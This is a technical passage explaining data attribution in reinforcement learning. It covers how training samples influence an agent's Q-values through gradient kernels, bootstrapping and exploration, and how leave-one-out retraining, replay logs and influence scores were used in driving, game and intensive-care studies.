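Suppose a nearby braking transition has an error of 1 and kernel values of 0.9 with braking and 0.8 with coasting in the query state. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a training step on this transition raises the value of braking by 0.09 and that of coasting by 0.08, so the gap between them grows by only 0.01. A distant transition with the same error and kernel values of 0.2 and 0 widens the gap by 0.02. The distant transition therefore has twice the effect on the gap that determines the decision, although it changes the value of braking much less.

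*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an update to a table of Q-values changes a single entry and has no direct effect on similar states. The table's gradient kernel is 1 for a state-action pair with itself and 0 for any two different pairs.

The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, but many programs use momentum, which replaces the current gradient with a running average of recent ones. If each step keeps 90% of the old average and adds 10% of the new gradient, the program takes about seven steps to apply half of a sample's total contribution to the weights, and it trains on several other batches in the meantime.

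### Similarity defined by training steps

The gradient kernel can serve as a definition of similarity for any neural network. Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2019), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, ask how far the output at $x'$ moves if someone adjusts the weights to move the output $f$ at $x$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The answer is $\varepsilon$ times

$$k^N(x,x') = \frac{\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')}{\lVert\nabla_\theta f(x)\rVert^2}$$

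This measure depends on the direction of the comparison. Suppose a network has two weights, and its output has gradients (2, 0) at $x$ and (1, 1) at $x'$, with dot product 2. Moving the output at $x$ by 0.1 then moves the output at $x'$ by 0.05, but moving the output at $x'$ by 0.1 moves the output at $x$ by 0.1. To get a symmetric score, Charpiat and colleagues divide the dot product by the lengths of both gradients. This gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.71 in this example.

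If the last layer is linear and has a constant term, two inputs whose gradients have a cosine similarity of exactly 1 must produce equal outputs. The gradient's entry for the constant term is always 1, so gradients that point in the same direction must also have the same length. Their entries for the other last-layer weights are the activations, so these must match too. Cosine similarity between activations alone doesn't guarantee equal outputs, as the example with half-sized activations showed. For gradient similarities slightly below 1, Charpiat and colleagues prove a bound on the difference in outputs. The bound shrinks as the similarity approaches 1, but it contains a constant that depends on the network.

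They tried the measure on a network that aligns aerial photographs with maps of buildings. For one patch of a residential area, it retrieved similar areas, while a common alternative, which compares activations in a separate image-recognition network, retrieved patches that made little sense. Sometimes their measure gave a high score to patches whose resemblance was unclear to a person, but we should expect some surprising neighbours from a measure of how a network treats its inputs. These examples are a few illustrations, not a systematic comparison.

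Each gradient takes up memory. Savushkin, Benkovich and Golubev point out in *Neural Random Projection* (2020) that it also requires an extra backward pass through the network. They use the activations of the last hidden layer instead, but warn that this layer normally discards information the task doesn't require. Their remedy changes how the network is trained, so it can't be used on an existing agent.

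Charpiat and colleagues left the training error out of their measure because they wanted a property of the network alone, and because the errors that remain at the end of training on noisy labels are mostly noise. Their kernel therefore measures how much an update at one input would change the output at another, but not how large the updates were. The size of an update depends on $\delta_i$, which can be close to zero even for the most similar sample in the buffer.

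Their aerial network also shows how little a single sample may contribute. They trained it on maps that were misaligned with the photographs by a median of 18 pixels, but after three rounds of training and realignment, its median error was 3.5 pixels. The network had in effect averaged the labels of similar inputs, so their errors largely cancelled out. Charpiat and colleagues estimated from the kernel that this reduced the noise to 2% of its original size, the same reduction as averaging 2,500 identical inputs with independent errors. If a Q-value depends on that many similar samples, showing five of them greatly overstates the importance of each.

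### How far updates spread in Q-networks

Updates can affect many states outside the batch. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, call these unintended changes churn. They cite an earlier finding that after one update of a double deep Q-network, the highest-valued action changed in about 10% of the states in the replay buffer. In a buffer of a million transitions, that would be about 100,000 states, while a standard batch contains 32. Most of these changes probably occur where the action gap is small, and later updates may reverse many of them.

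The network's design also affects how widely an update spreads. Achiam and colleagues measured the gradient kernel on 1,000 state-action pairs from each of three simulated robot tasks. In deeper networks, the kernel between different inputs tended to be larger relative to the kernel of an input with itself. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, often spread updates the most. These networks were untrained, however, and the kernel changes as the weights change.

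Moving a neighbour's Q-value doesn't necessarily improve it. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, study a quantity called interference, which for two inputs $x$ and $y$ is

$$\rho_{x,y} = \delta_x\,\delta_y\,k(x,y)$$

If it is positive, a step on $x$ reduces the error at $y$. If it is negative, the step makes that error worse. Two very similar states with errors of opposite sign therefore harm each other's estimates, and the harm increases with their similarity. (Related work also calls such measures "stiffness" or "elasticity", according to *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022).)

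Bootstrapping can easily produce errors of opposite sign. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, six consecutive states bring no rewards and there is no discounting. If the network values them at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, each of the first five has a target one higher than its value, and a step that raises all five values moves each towards its target. If the values are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2, the errors are equally large but alternate in sign, so any step that moves all the values in the same direction moves about half of them away from their targets.

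Bengio and colleagues trained networks on the Atari games MsPacman, Asterix and Seaquest and measured how an update on one frame changed the errors of frames up to 30 steps before or after it. When they trained a network to copy the Q-values of a finished agent, an update also reduced the errors of nearby frames, mostly within ten steps. With ordinary Q-learning, this benefit was less than a tenth as large, and with some optimisers it was slightly negative. In MsPacman, gradients of neighbouring frames became more alike as the targets relied more on recorded rewards and less on bootstrapping.

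These results suggest that training on one frame often teaches the network only a little about the next, even though consecutive frames are nearly identical. Bengio and colleagues compare the resulting networks to lookup tables. But they measured average changes in error, which can be near zero when larger changes in opposite directions cancel out, so the neighbours' Q-values may still have changed.

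An engineer can measure the effect of a single step more directly by saving the weights, training on the sample, and recomputing the query's Q-value. *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends a similar approach for changes in error, because comparing gradients is approximate and takes more computation.

### Adding up the steps

The program may draw a transition many times during training, and both its error and the kernel change between draws. A rough estimate of its total direct effect on the query is

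$$\sum_{t} \alpha\,\delta_i^{(t)}\,k^{(t)}\big((s,a),(s_i,a_i)\big)$$

where $t$ runs over the steps that used the transition. The braking transition from the first section had an error of 1.5 on one draw and −2.6 on a later one. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a kernel value of 0.5 both times, its contributions to the query are 0.075 and −0.13. Together they lower the value of braking by 0.055, even though a display could present this transition as a precedent for braking.

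For an infinitely wide network, this sum becomes exact in a sense, because the kernel stays constant during training. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) shows that in a deterministic environment, the Q-value at any input is its starting value plus a sum of kernel-weighted terms from all past batches. Samples that appear repeatedly carry more weight, and the order of the batches affects the Q-value.

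The weight of each term depends on the network's estimates at that moment and on targets from a frozen earlier network, and earlier batches shaped both. Deleting a sample from an early batch would therefore change the terms of later batches too. The sample's own term doesn't include these later effects, so subtracting it wouldn't give the Q-value that training without the sample would have produced.

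### Influence through other samples' targets

A corridor with three states, called start, middle and last, shows how much training samples can change a Q-value through targets alone. Moving right takes the agent from start to middle and from middle to last, with a reward of 0 each time. Moving right from last ends the episode with a reward of 1. At start, the agent can also leave, which ends the episode with a reward of 0.5. The discount factor is 0.9.

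The agent keeps its Q-values in a table, and they all start at 0. Time limits cut most of its attempts short, so the replay buffer holds twenty copies of the transition from start to middle, five from middle to last, and one with the final reward. It also holds one transition in which the agent left. Training continues on this fixed buffer until the values stop changing.

For simplicity, suppose each update sets the value to its target. When the program first draws a copy of the start transition, the target is $0 + 0.9\times0 = 0$, so nothing changes. The rewarded transition then sets the value of moving right from the last state to 1. Drawing the start transition again changes nothing, because the value at the middle state is still 0. Drawing the middle transition raises that value to 0.9, and the next draw of any copy of the start transition sets the value of moving right from the start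 state to $0.9\times0.9 = 0.81$. Since 0.81 is more than 0.5, the agent moves right.

A similar-sample explanation of this choice would show five copies of the start transition. They match the query perfectly, but each has a reward of 0, and nothing on the display would account for a value of 0.81. Training again after various deletions gives these results:

| Deleted from the buffer | Value of moving right | Value of leaving | Action at start |
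|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.81 | 0.5 | Right |
| One copy of the start transition | 0.81 | 0.5 | Right |
| All twenty copies | 0 | 0.5 | Leave |
| One copy of the middle transition | 0.81 | 0.5 | Right |
| All five copies | 0 | 0.5 | Leave |
| The rewarded transition | 0 | 0.5 | Leave |
| The transition in which the agent left | 0.81 | 0 | Right |

The leave-one-out influence of each nearest neighbour on the choice is zero. The rewarded transition is two steps away and comes from a state that may look completely different, yet deleting it reduces the value of moving right from 0.81 to 0 and flips the action. Lowering its reward below about 0.62 would also be enough, because moving right would then be worth less than 0.5 and the agent would leave. For their driving agent, Irfan and colleagues similarly distinguished between removing a whole update and removing only the penalty it contained.

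The one-step formula misses this influence. In a Q-table, the gradient kernel between the start and last states is 0, so a step on the rewarded transition does not directly change the start state's value. After training, every error is also 0, so the formula assigns no influence to any transition, including the copies of the start transition.

The reward affects the Q-value at the start by changing the training targets of the other transitions. Bengio and colleagues describe this as information flowing from newly visited states to known ones. In general, if a sample raises the highest Q-value in a state by $\Delta$, it raises the target of every transition into that state by $\gamma\Delta$, and the effect shrinks by another factor of $\gamma$ at each earlier step. The size of the effect at the query depends on time and discounting, not on visual resemblance.

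A target network adds a delay because it is a frozen copy that is refreshed only periodically. The last state's value must be copied into it before the middle transition can learn from that value, and the middle state's value must be copied before the start transition can learn from it. The reward therefore needs two refreshes to reach the start. Bengio and colleagues refreshed the copy every 10,000 steps in one set-up, so this would take at least 10,000 steps there. A log that records only the samples used just before a Q-value rose would list the start transitions and omit the reward.

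Targets that include rewards from more steps shorten this route. If the program stored the full return with each transition, as neural episodic control partly does, the start transition of the successful attempt would have a target of 0.81 from the recorded rewards alone. That copy would then contain the information that moving right is worthwhile, although the other nineteen copies might not.

In a deep Q-network, the direct and bootstrapped routes operate together. Tang and Berseth describe a chain in which an update unintentionally changes the values of states outside the batch, those values enter later targets, and the resulting updates change further values. A sample may therefore affect the query through the targets of states that don't lead to it.

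### Groups, substitutes and chains

Any one of the twenty start copies is enough for the table to learn the value 0.81, so deleting copies makes no difference as long as one remains. If the buffer also held a second copy of the rewarded transition, deleting either copy would leave the agent's action unchanged. An engineer who tested each sample in that buffer individually would find no influential experience of moving right, even though the agent's choice to move right still depends on those experiences collectively.

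The start, middle and rewarded transitions, by contrast, are all necessary, and none is sufficient on its own. Deleting all the copies of any one kind lowers the value by 0.81. The three effects add up to 2.43, three times the value they are supposed to explain, so it makes no sense to use deletions alone to assign each sample a percentage share of the decision.

One experience can also make up for the loss of another. Suppose the last state has a second action that ends the episode with a reward of 0.9, and the buffer contains a transition with that action. Deleting the original reward would then lower the value at start only from 0.81 to 0.729, and the agent would still move right. How much a sample matters therefore depends on what else is in the buffer, which a similarity score between the sample and the query doesn't measure.

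With a neural network, deleting all twenty start copies might not bring the value at start to 0, because updates in other states also change it. Suppose the Q-value of moving right is the dot product of a weight vector, initially zero, and the state's unit-length feature vector. The feature vectors of start and middle have a dot product of $c$, and each has a dot product of 0 with that of the last state. After training without any start transitions, the value at middle is still 0.9, and the value at start is $0.9c$. The agent still moves right if $c$ is 0.8, which gives a value of 0.72, but leaves if $c$ is 0.5, which gives 0.45.

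The same mechanism gives values to actions the agent has hardly tried. Achiam and colleagues note that when a state-action pair is missing from the data, only updates on other pairs can change its Q-value, and bootstrapping then passes any error on to earlier states. If the buffer contains no example of the car accelerating near a junction, the value of 2.0 for accelerating there may come mostly from samples of accelerating on open roads. A search for similar cases of acceleration would return those samples, but it might miss the braking and coasting transitions that also changed this value through the shared weights.

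Similar samples are less redundant when their outcomes vary. Suppose twenty copies of a transition each end the episode, ten with a reward of 10 and ten with a reward of 0. The average reward, 5, is the value that minimises the squared error. Deleting one copy with a reward of 10 lowers this value to $90/19 \approx 4.74$. Each neighbour now has a small influence on the value, and it matters which outcomes the display includes.

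### Influence through the agent's behaviour

The replay buffer stayed fixed in the corridor, but during ordinary training the agent keeps collecting transitions, and its current Q-values largely determine which ones. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) describes this as a circular dependence between the data and the model.

If the rewarded transition is removed from the buffer and the agent continues to explore, it leaves at start unless a random action moves it right. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and two actions, it moves right in 5% of episodes. If one in twenty of these attempts reaches the reward before the time limit, as in the original buffer, the agent finds the reward in 0.25% of episodes, or once in 400 on average. With the transition still in the buffer, it would move right in 95% of episodes and find the reward about once in 21. Removing one rewarded transition therefore makes later ones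 much rarer.

The agent can recover from this loss while it keeps exploring. The chance that it still hasn't found the reward again is 78% after 100 episodes and 8% after 1,000. Once it finds the reward and trains on it, the value at start climbs back to 0.81 and the agent moves right again. Whether the deleted transition influenced the decision therefore depends on when we check the decision. If $\epsilon$ had fallen to zero by the time the sample disappeared, the agent would keep leaving forever.

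The size of the buffer affects this route too. A rare success keeps influencing the network as long as it stays in the buffer. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests that replay can amplify rare but informative events in this way. In its experiments with buffers of 100 to a million transitions, buffer size strongly affected the attention that trained Breakout agents gave to the bricks. Changing the buffer's size changed the whole mix of data, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of any particular event.

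*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) notes that tracing this route exactly would require following both the agent's interactions with its environment and the later draws from the buffer. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that including effects on later data barely improved influence estimates over two rounds of PPO training, though two rounds leave little time for behaviour to diverge.

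### When the nearest samples do matter

A close neighbour can be decisive if no other sample can substitute for it. If the corridor's buffer held only one copy of the start transition, deleting it would bring the value of moving right to 0 and the agent would leave. The gradient kernel can help identify such cases. Charpiat and colleagues count how many samples are very similar to a given one, and observe that a network can learn almost any output for an isolated sample because doing so doesn't disturb the others.

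Neighbours also matter more when they contain the outcome. The transition in which the agent left has a target of exactly 0.5, regardless of what else is in the buffer. If moving right were worth only 0.3, deleting this transition would change the chosen action from leaving to moving right, because the value of leaving would drop to 0.

A transition can have both a high kernel value and a large error when a familiar situation has a surprising outcome. Suppose the car accelerates at a junction, where the Q-value of accelerating is 2.0, and a collision ends the episode with a reward of −100. The error is −102. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a kernel value of 0.9, one step on this transition lowers the value of accelerating at a similar junction by about 0.92. A transition with the same kernel value but an error of 0.01 would change it by only 0.00009. Here the most similar sample of the rejected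 action could well be among the most influential samples.

But even a collision in a nearly identical scene can lose most of its influence if the network doesn't distinguish that scene from harmless ones. Suppose the car once coasted into the fallen motorcyclist, with a target of −100, and 999 other transitions show it coasting safely over shadows, each with a target of 8. If all 1,000 states have exactly the same features, the network must give coasting the same value in all of them, and the best fit is the average target, about 7.9. Deleting the collision would raise that value by only about 0.1. If the encoder gave the motorcyclist distinct features, the same transition could lower the value of coasting towards him to −100.

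## What happens to a decision when training samples are removed?

An engineer can test whether a training sample influenced a decision by removing the sample, retraining the agent and checking whether it still makes the same choice. The result depends on which parts of the original training the engineer holds fixed.

### Three ways to remove a sample

Suppose the car once accelerated at a wet junction and crashed, and has braked there ever since. An engineer who suspects that the crash taught it to brake could do any of the following:

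- Retrain on a fixed dataset. The engineer deletes the crash from the stored transitions and trains a new network on the rest. This shows whether the remaining data would still teach an agent to brake.
- Replay the training log. If the program recorded every update, the engineer repeats them in the same order from the same starting weights and leaves out those that used the crash. This shows what the crash contributed to this particular training run.
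- Rerun the interaction. The engineer erases the crash and lets the agent go on driving and collecting new transitions. This shows whether the car would have learned to brake if the crash had never happened.

The tests can give conflicting answers about how much the original crash mattered. The car stopped accelerating at the junction after the crash, so its records contain no second crash there. If the engineer removes the crash and then retrains on the fixed dataset or replays the log, the remaining data may contain no evidence that accelerating is dangerous, and the car may well accelerate. In a rerun, the car keeps accelerating because nothing has discouraged it. If 5% of its attempts end in a crash, the chance of at least one crash in the next 100 attempts is 99.4%, so it almost certainly learns to brake even without the original crash.

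*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* makes the same distinction. In ordinary supervised learning, leaving out one use of a sample changes the course of training but not the source of the data. When an agent collects its own data, leaving out that use can also change the data the agent collects later.

The engineer also has to decide what "removing" means. A standard deep Q-network trains on each transition about eight times, so the engineer could leave a transition out of all those updates or only one. Leaving it out shrinks the batch from 32 transitions to 31. Replacing it with another transition keeps the batch size but gives the replacement extra weight.

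### Separating the effect from chance

Two networks trained on the same data can make different decisions because they started from different random weights or saw the batches in a different order. A single retraining therefore can't show that a removed sample caused a change. A better measure of leave-one-out influence averages over $K$ pairs of training runs:

$$I_i(s,a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(Q^{(k)}_{-i}(s,a) - Q^{(k)}(s,a)\Big)$$

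Here $Q^{(k)}$ comes from run $k$ on all the data and $Q^{(k)}_{-i}$ from its partner without sample $i$.

Suppose removing a sample narrows the gap between braking and coasting by 0.1, while the gap varies by chance between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 50 independent runs that include the sample and 50 that don't, the standard error of the difference is 0.1, as large as the effect. Pairing the runs so that both start from the same weights and use the same batch order cancels some of the chance variation. *LoRIF* (2026) used such pairs to test 50 training samples for a small language model. With 50 pairs per sample, this took 2,550 training runs, although the training set contained only 1,024 short texts.

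Rerunning training also takes a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues used 256 retraining runs to measure how deleting training samples affected an agent in FrozenLake, a small grid game, when each deletion could change the data the agent collected next.

A useful control is to remove the same number of random samples. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) did this with a language model trained by reinforcement learning on its own answers. The experimenters had planted a habit of answering one nonsense word with another, so they knew which training answers had encouraged it. Training without those answers lowered the share of test prompts that triggered the habit by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing an equal number of other answers changed nothing. In one run, the habit still appeared in about 65% of tests after the removal because an earlier warm-up phase had taught it,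 so the removal measured only what the answers added to that earlier learning.

### Replaying a driving agent's log

Irfan and colleagues used a driving agent that kept its Q-values in a table, and they logged every update with its transition and step size. Replaying the complete log reproduced the trained table exactly, so any difference after an edit to the log came from the edit rather than random variation.

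The agent drove in CARLA, a driving simulator, and chose one of nine combinations of steering and pedals every 0.2 seconds. Its state consisted of seven coarse features, such as speed, position in the lane and the distance to an object ahead. It earned reward for progress and for reaching the goal. It lost 100 points for leaving the road, which also ended the episode, and one point for a minor hazard, such as touching the edge of the lane. Training went through six stages, from a straight road to a 232-metre loop with four junctions, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. Each stage started with the table from the previous stage.

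The experiment compared three versions of the agent at each stage. The full agent learned from the whole log. The "skip" agent learned from the same log without the updates that involved a hazard. The "neutralise" agent kept those updates but not their penalties, so a road departure still ended the episode but no longer subtracted 100 points. The table shows the number of new starting positions, out of 40, from which each agent reached the goal.

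| Stage | Full | Skip | Neutralise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

On the full task, the edits covered only the last 1,200 episodes. Both altered agents still had everything from the earlier stages in their starting tables, and neither ever reached the goal. But the hazards made up 75,614 of the 344,627 updates (22%), and the experiment had no control that removed as many ordinary updates. Some of the damage may come from the number of edits rather than from losing what agents learn from the hazards.

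In two stages, keeping a hazard without its penalty did more harm than deleting it. Without the penalty, the log still contains the reward for progress that the agent earned while cutting the corner, so the dangerous action can look attractive. Deleting the update leaves the action's earlier value in place.

That earlier value can cause problems. Irfan and colleagues also tested six small textbook tasks, including CliffWalking, in which moving right from the start means falling off a cliff. The full agent valued this move at −109.17. In the skip agent's table, the value stayed at its initial 0.00, and the agent fell off the cliff repeatedly until time ran out. The neutralise agent still moved up, away from the cliff. Deleting every record of a mistake therefore leaves the agent with its starting value for that move or, in a deep Q-network, with that value as changed by updates for other states.

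FrozenLake gives no penalty for falling into a hole, so removing penalties changed nothing. Deleting the samples of falls still lowered the success rate from 11.0% to 7.5%, which suggests that the agent learned from the episode ending.

### Single decisions in the log

To explain individual decisions, Irfan and colleagues looked at starts from which the full agent reached the goal and an altered agent failed. From the altered agent's last ten decisions, they picked the latest one where the full agent would have acted differently. Merging repeated cases left 47 decisions. For each, they searched for the smallest group of hazards that would make the full agent change its choice if they were removed or no longer carried penalties.

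The search succeeded for all 47 decisions. In 46 of them, the agent switched to the action the failing agent had taken, and in the remaining case it chose a different action. The median group contained one experience.

Irfan and colleagues traced a decision to steer left and brake to one earlier road departure, and separated the effect of the event from that of its penalty. The full agent preferred this action to driving straight with the throttle on by 6.14 points. Without the road departure, it preferred driving straight by 1.49. When they kept the road departure but removed its penalty, the agent still preferred to steer left and brake, but only by 0.48. The experience shifted the gap by 7.63 points, of which the penalty accounted for 5.66. The other 1.97 came from the remaining reward and the end of the episode, and was enough by itself to reverse the preference.

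Changing a table entry doesn't necessarily change where the car ends up. In another test, the failing agent drove up to the explained decision and the full agent then took over. The full agent reached the goal in three of nine valid cases. In the other six, the handover came at most four steps before the car left the road, too late to recover. Without the experiences that explained the decision, the full agent failed in all nine cases.

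Several features of the experiment make such small groups easier to find:

- Many of the agent's choices were near ties. On the full task, the median gap between its two best actions was 0.009, so a tiny change could reverse the order.
- In five of the 47 decisions, the agent had never updated the value of the action it chose. In four, the two actions had exactly equal values and a fixed order of actions decided between them.
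- Irfan and colleagues trained each stage only once, so another run might rest on different experiences.
- The full agent rarely met these situations itself. It passed through the explained state in only 38 of the 140 cases from which the 47 decisions came.

The replay also left exploration unchanged. In a real training run without the deleted road departure, the agent might have tried the same action again, and a rule-based teacher that sometimes took control might have stepped in at different times.

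### Similar states, different actions

Of the 46 groups that produced the failing agent's action, 29 consisted of earlier attempts at the rejected action in the same state. A similarity search that includes the rejected action would find this state at distance zero, which counts in favour of retrieval. But every stored attempt at that action in that state is equally close, so the search would need another criterion, such as the size of the penalty, to pick out the attempt that ended off the road.

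In another 15 groups, the experiences came from the state that the rejected action leads to. Decisions are only 0.2 seconds apart, so that state may look much like the explained state, and a search over learned features might find it too. The viewer would still have to work out that this state matters as a consequence of the rejected action, not as a precedent for the chosen one. The last two groups contained all the hazards recorded in the explained state.

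The search covered only the explained state and the states that either action leads to, so we can't conclude from these numbers that influential samples usually lie close to the query. The search would have missed the decisive reward in the corridor example, which was two steps away. The groups are the smallest among nearby candidates, but a smaller or equally effective group might exist elsewhere in the log.

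The search also considered only hazards. When Irfan and colleagues removed ordinary, unpenalised attempts at the rejected action in the same state, the choice changed in 6 of the 26 decisions where such attempts existed. Removing random hazards from elsewhere never changed a decision, but this is a weak control for a table, where an update in one state affects another only through bootstrapping. A stronger control would remove the same number of experiences from the most similar other states. If that also reversed decisions often, similarity would be a better guide to influence than these results can show.

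### Retraining without clusters of trajectories

Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, looked for influential experience by retraining. They worked with offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset and never acts during training, so removing data can't change what it collects. Their unit was the trajectory, a sequence of consecutive states, actions and rewards. Testing every possible set of trajectories would take far too many training runs, so they grouped them first:

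1. A sequence model, the kind of network that processes text, converts each trajectory into a vector.
2. A clustering program groups similar vectors and chooses the number of groups itself.
3. The program summarises each version of the dataset, complete or with one cluster missing, as a single vector.
4. For each cluster, it trains a new agent without that cluster, with the same starting weights and settings as the original.
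5. At the state to be explained, it finds the clusters whose removal changes the action most. If several are tied, it selects the one whose removal changes the dataset's vector least.

The experiments used 60 trajectories in a grid-world with goals and lava, 717 in Seaquest and 1,000 in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Clustering produced 10 groups for the grid-world, 8 for Seaquest and 10 for HalfCheetah. A person could recognise some of these groups, such as "falling into lava" or "filling oxygen".

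In the grid-world, removing any cluster lowered the estimated value of the starting state, with the largest drop from 0.306 to 0.286. Agents trained without a cluster chose different actions from the original agent in 2% to 14% of states. Three clusters received all the attributions, and Deshmukh and colleagues say the influential clusters contain information about reaching goals and avoiding lava.

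The Seaquest results are much harder to interpret. Whichever cluster they removed, the retrained agent chose a different action from the original agent 90% to 94% of the time. Seaquest has 18 possible actions, so two agents choosing uniformly at random would differ about 94% of the time. The changes may mean that training was unstable or that many actions were equally good, rather than that every cluster was crucial. Retraining without a random set of trajectories, or on the full data with new starting weights, would have helped distinguish these explanations, but they report no such control.

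When every removal changes most actions, the tie-break matters a great deal. The share of decisions attributed to each Seaquest cluster falls almost steadily, from 31% to about 4%, as the change in the dataset's vector grows. The two clusters with the most attributions are the two whose removal raised the estimated value of the starting state, from 86.0 to 87.3 and 89.2. Removing a different cluster cut this estimate to 3.0, yet that cluster received only 3% of the attributions. According to the paper's text, the original agent's estimate matches or exceeds all the others, but in the paper's own figures at least one other agent has a higher estimate in each of Seaquest, HalfCheetah and Breakout.

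Deshmukh and colleagues repeated the Seaquest test with a form of Q-learning designed for fixed datasets and concluded that the same clusters mattered. The attribution shares are similar, but the reported rates of changed actions match those of the first algorithm to four decimal places in all eight rows. Separately trained agents are very unlikely to produce such a match, so it is probably a copying error.

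### Distant trajectories in the grid-world

One grid-world example seems to show directly that influence doesn't require similarity. The agent moves right in cell (1,1), and the method attributes this to three trajectories, only one of which passes through that cell. Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that distant experiences can significantly influence a decision.

The conclusion is plausible, given how bootstrapping works, but the example doesn't establish it. The retraining left out a whole cluster at once. The program then showed the viewer the three trajectories from that cluster that best matched the state and action in question. The cluster included the nearby trajectory through cell (1,1) as well as the distant ones, and removing the nearby one alone could have caused the change. Separating their effects would take at least two more training runs, one that leaves out only the nearby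 trajectory and one that leaves out only the distant ones.

Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, a reproducibility study, found another problem with this cell. After the removal, all four actions there had the same value. The removal erased the agent's preference for moving right, but the agent's next action depended only on how the program broke ties. They also measured the distance between states and the trajectories credited with the decisions, because the original evidence for distant influence was mostly a few pictures. The original claims held in some environments but not in others.

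The original code covered only the grid-world, so anyone repeating the other experiments had to rebuild them. *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"* (Feng, Bot and colleagues, 2024) did so for Seaquest and HalfCheetah. The researchers judged the method more favourably, but their participants found its explanations harder to interpret in the more complex environments.

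The size of the removed unit is also a problem. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that a long trajectory may contain several behaviours, and attribute actions to shorter segments instead. If a recorded drive contains a careful stop, a lane change and a collision, removing the whole drive can't show which part the car learned to brake from. Removing smaller units gives a more precise answer but requires more training runs. It also raises the problem of substitutes again, where removing one of many similar segments changes nothing.

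### A value estimate built from neighbours

For some methods, an engineer can calculate the exact effect of a removal without training again. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, did this for estimates of how well a policy would perform, based on data collected under a different policy. Hospitals need such estimates because they can't safely try out an untested treatment policy on patients. The influence of transition $j$ is the change in the estimate $\hat v$ after its removal:

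$$I_j = \hat v_{-j} - \hat v$$

Their main estimator averages over neighbours. To value action $a$ in state $x$, it finds the $N$ recorded transitions with the same action whose states lie within a fixed distance, and takes the mean of their targets:

$$\hat q(x,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\big(r_k + \gamma\,\hat q'_k\big)$$

Here $\hat q'_k$ is the estimated value of the action the policy would take in the next state of transition $k$. The estimator calculates it from neighbours in the same way.

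Removing a transition can change a value by two routes. If $j$ is one of the $N$ neighbours, the mean changes directly by

$$\frac{\hat q(x,a) - (r_j+\gamma\,\hat q'_j)}{N-1}$$

If the targets of five neighbours average 6 and one of them, transition $j$, has a target of 2, removing $j$ raises the value by 4/4 = 1. With 50 neighbours, the value would rise by only 4/49, or about 0.08. If the transition's target equals the mean, removing it has no direct effect, however closely the transition resembles the query.

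Removing a transition can also change the query's value indirectly, through intermediate transitions, even if the removed transition does not resemble the query. Suppose one of the query's five neighbours, $k$, leads to a state that has only two neighbours, with targets of 10 and 2, so the estimate for that state is 6. Removing the transition with the target of 10 lowers the estimate to 2. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target of $k$ falls by 3.6, and the query's value falls by a fifth of that, or 0.72.

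In this estimator, removing a sample can affect the query only through a chain of neighbours, so influence is tied to similarity by construction. But the query's own neighbours aren't necessarily the most influential samples. Their influence depends on how many other neighbours they have, how unusual their outcomes are and which states they lead to.

Gottesman and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated agent moving across a plane, and repeated the experiment 200 times with new data. They thinned out the data in two regions, only one of which led to rewards. Transitions in that region had much more influence than those in a region with plenty of data. Transitions in the other thinned region had almost no influence, although they also had few neighbours.

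They also observed that removing any one transition from a sequence that leads to a large reward often has the same effect as removing the entire sequence. In those cases, an expert needs to inspect only one of the transitions, provided the display also shows what came before and after it.

### Influence as a warning about bad data

Gottesman and colleagues wanted experts to check the transitions on which an estimate depends most. They flagged any whose removal would change the estimate by more than 5%. In a cancer simulator, they evaluated a policy of giving chemotherapy for 15 months and then stopping:

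| Data | What the method flagged | Error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of data | Nothing | Under 1% |
| Too little data | A sequence that ends where no neighbours exist | 38% |
| Somewhat random responses | Several typical transitions | 8% |
| Extreme outliers | Transitions that depart sharply from the expected course | 23% |

In the second case, the program can reject the estimate by itself, because the data contain no example of what the policy would do next. The last two cases require an expert to recognise which patients are typical and which are outliers.

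When applied to real intensive-care records of patients with dangerously low blood pressure, the method flagged six of 6,863 transitions. One of them had an influence of 29% on the estimate. In that transition, a patient's blood pressure dropped sharply and the staff gave no treatment. An intensive-care doctor saw that the patient was alert and otherwise stable, and concluded that the reading was either a measurement error or a harmless brief dip. Replacing the reading with the patient's last normal one stopped the method from flagging the transition. Another flagged transition came from a wrong time stamp, which made a treatment appear one step too late.

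A list of similar patients might well have included the faulty reading, but its similarity would not have shown how much the evaluation depended on it. The influence score does show this, but only for the estimator in use. When Gottesman and colleagues applied three other estimators to one set of simulated cancer data, the five most influential trajectories were different for each estimator. The score also does not explain an agent's decision. As *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* points out, it measures how sensitive an evaluation is, whereas explaining a decision requires knowing how the agent would have turned out after different training.

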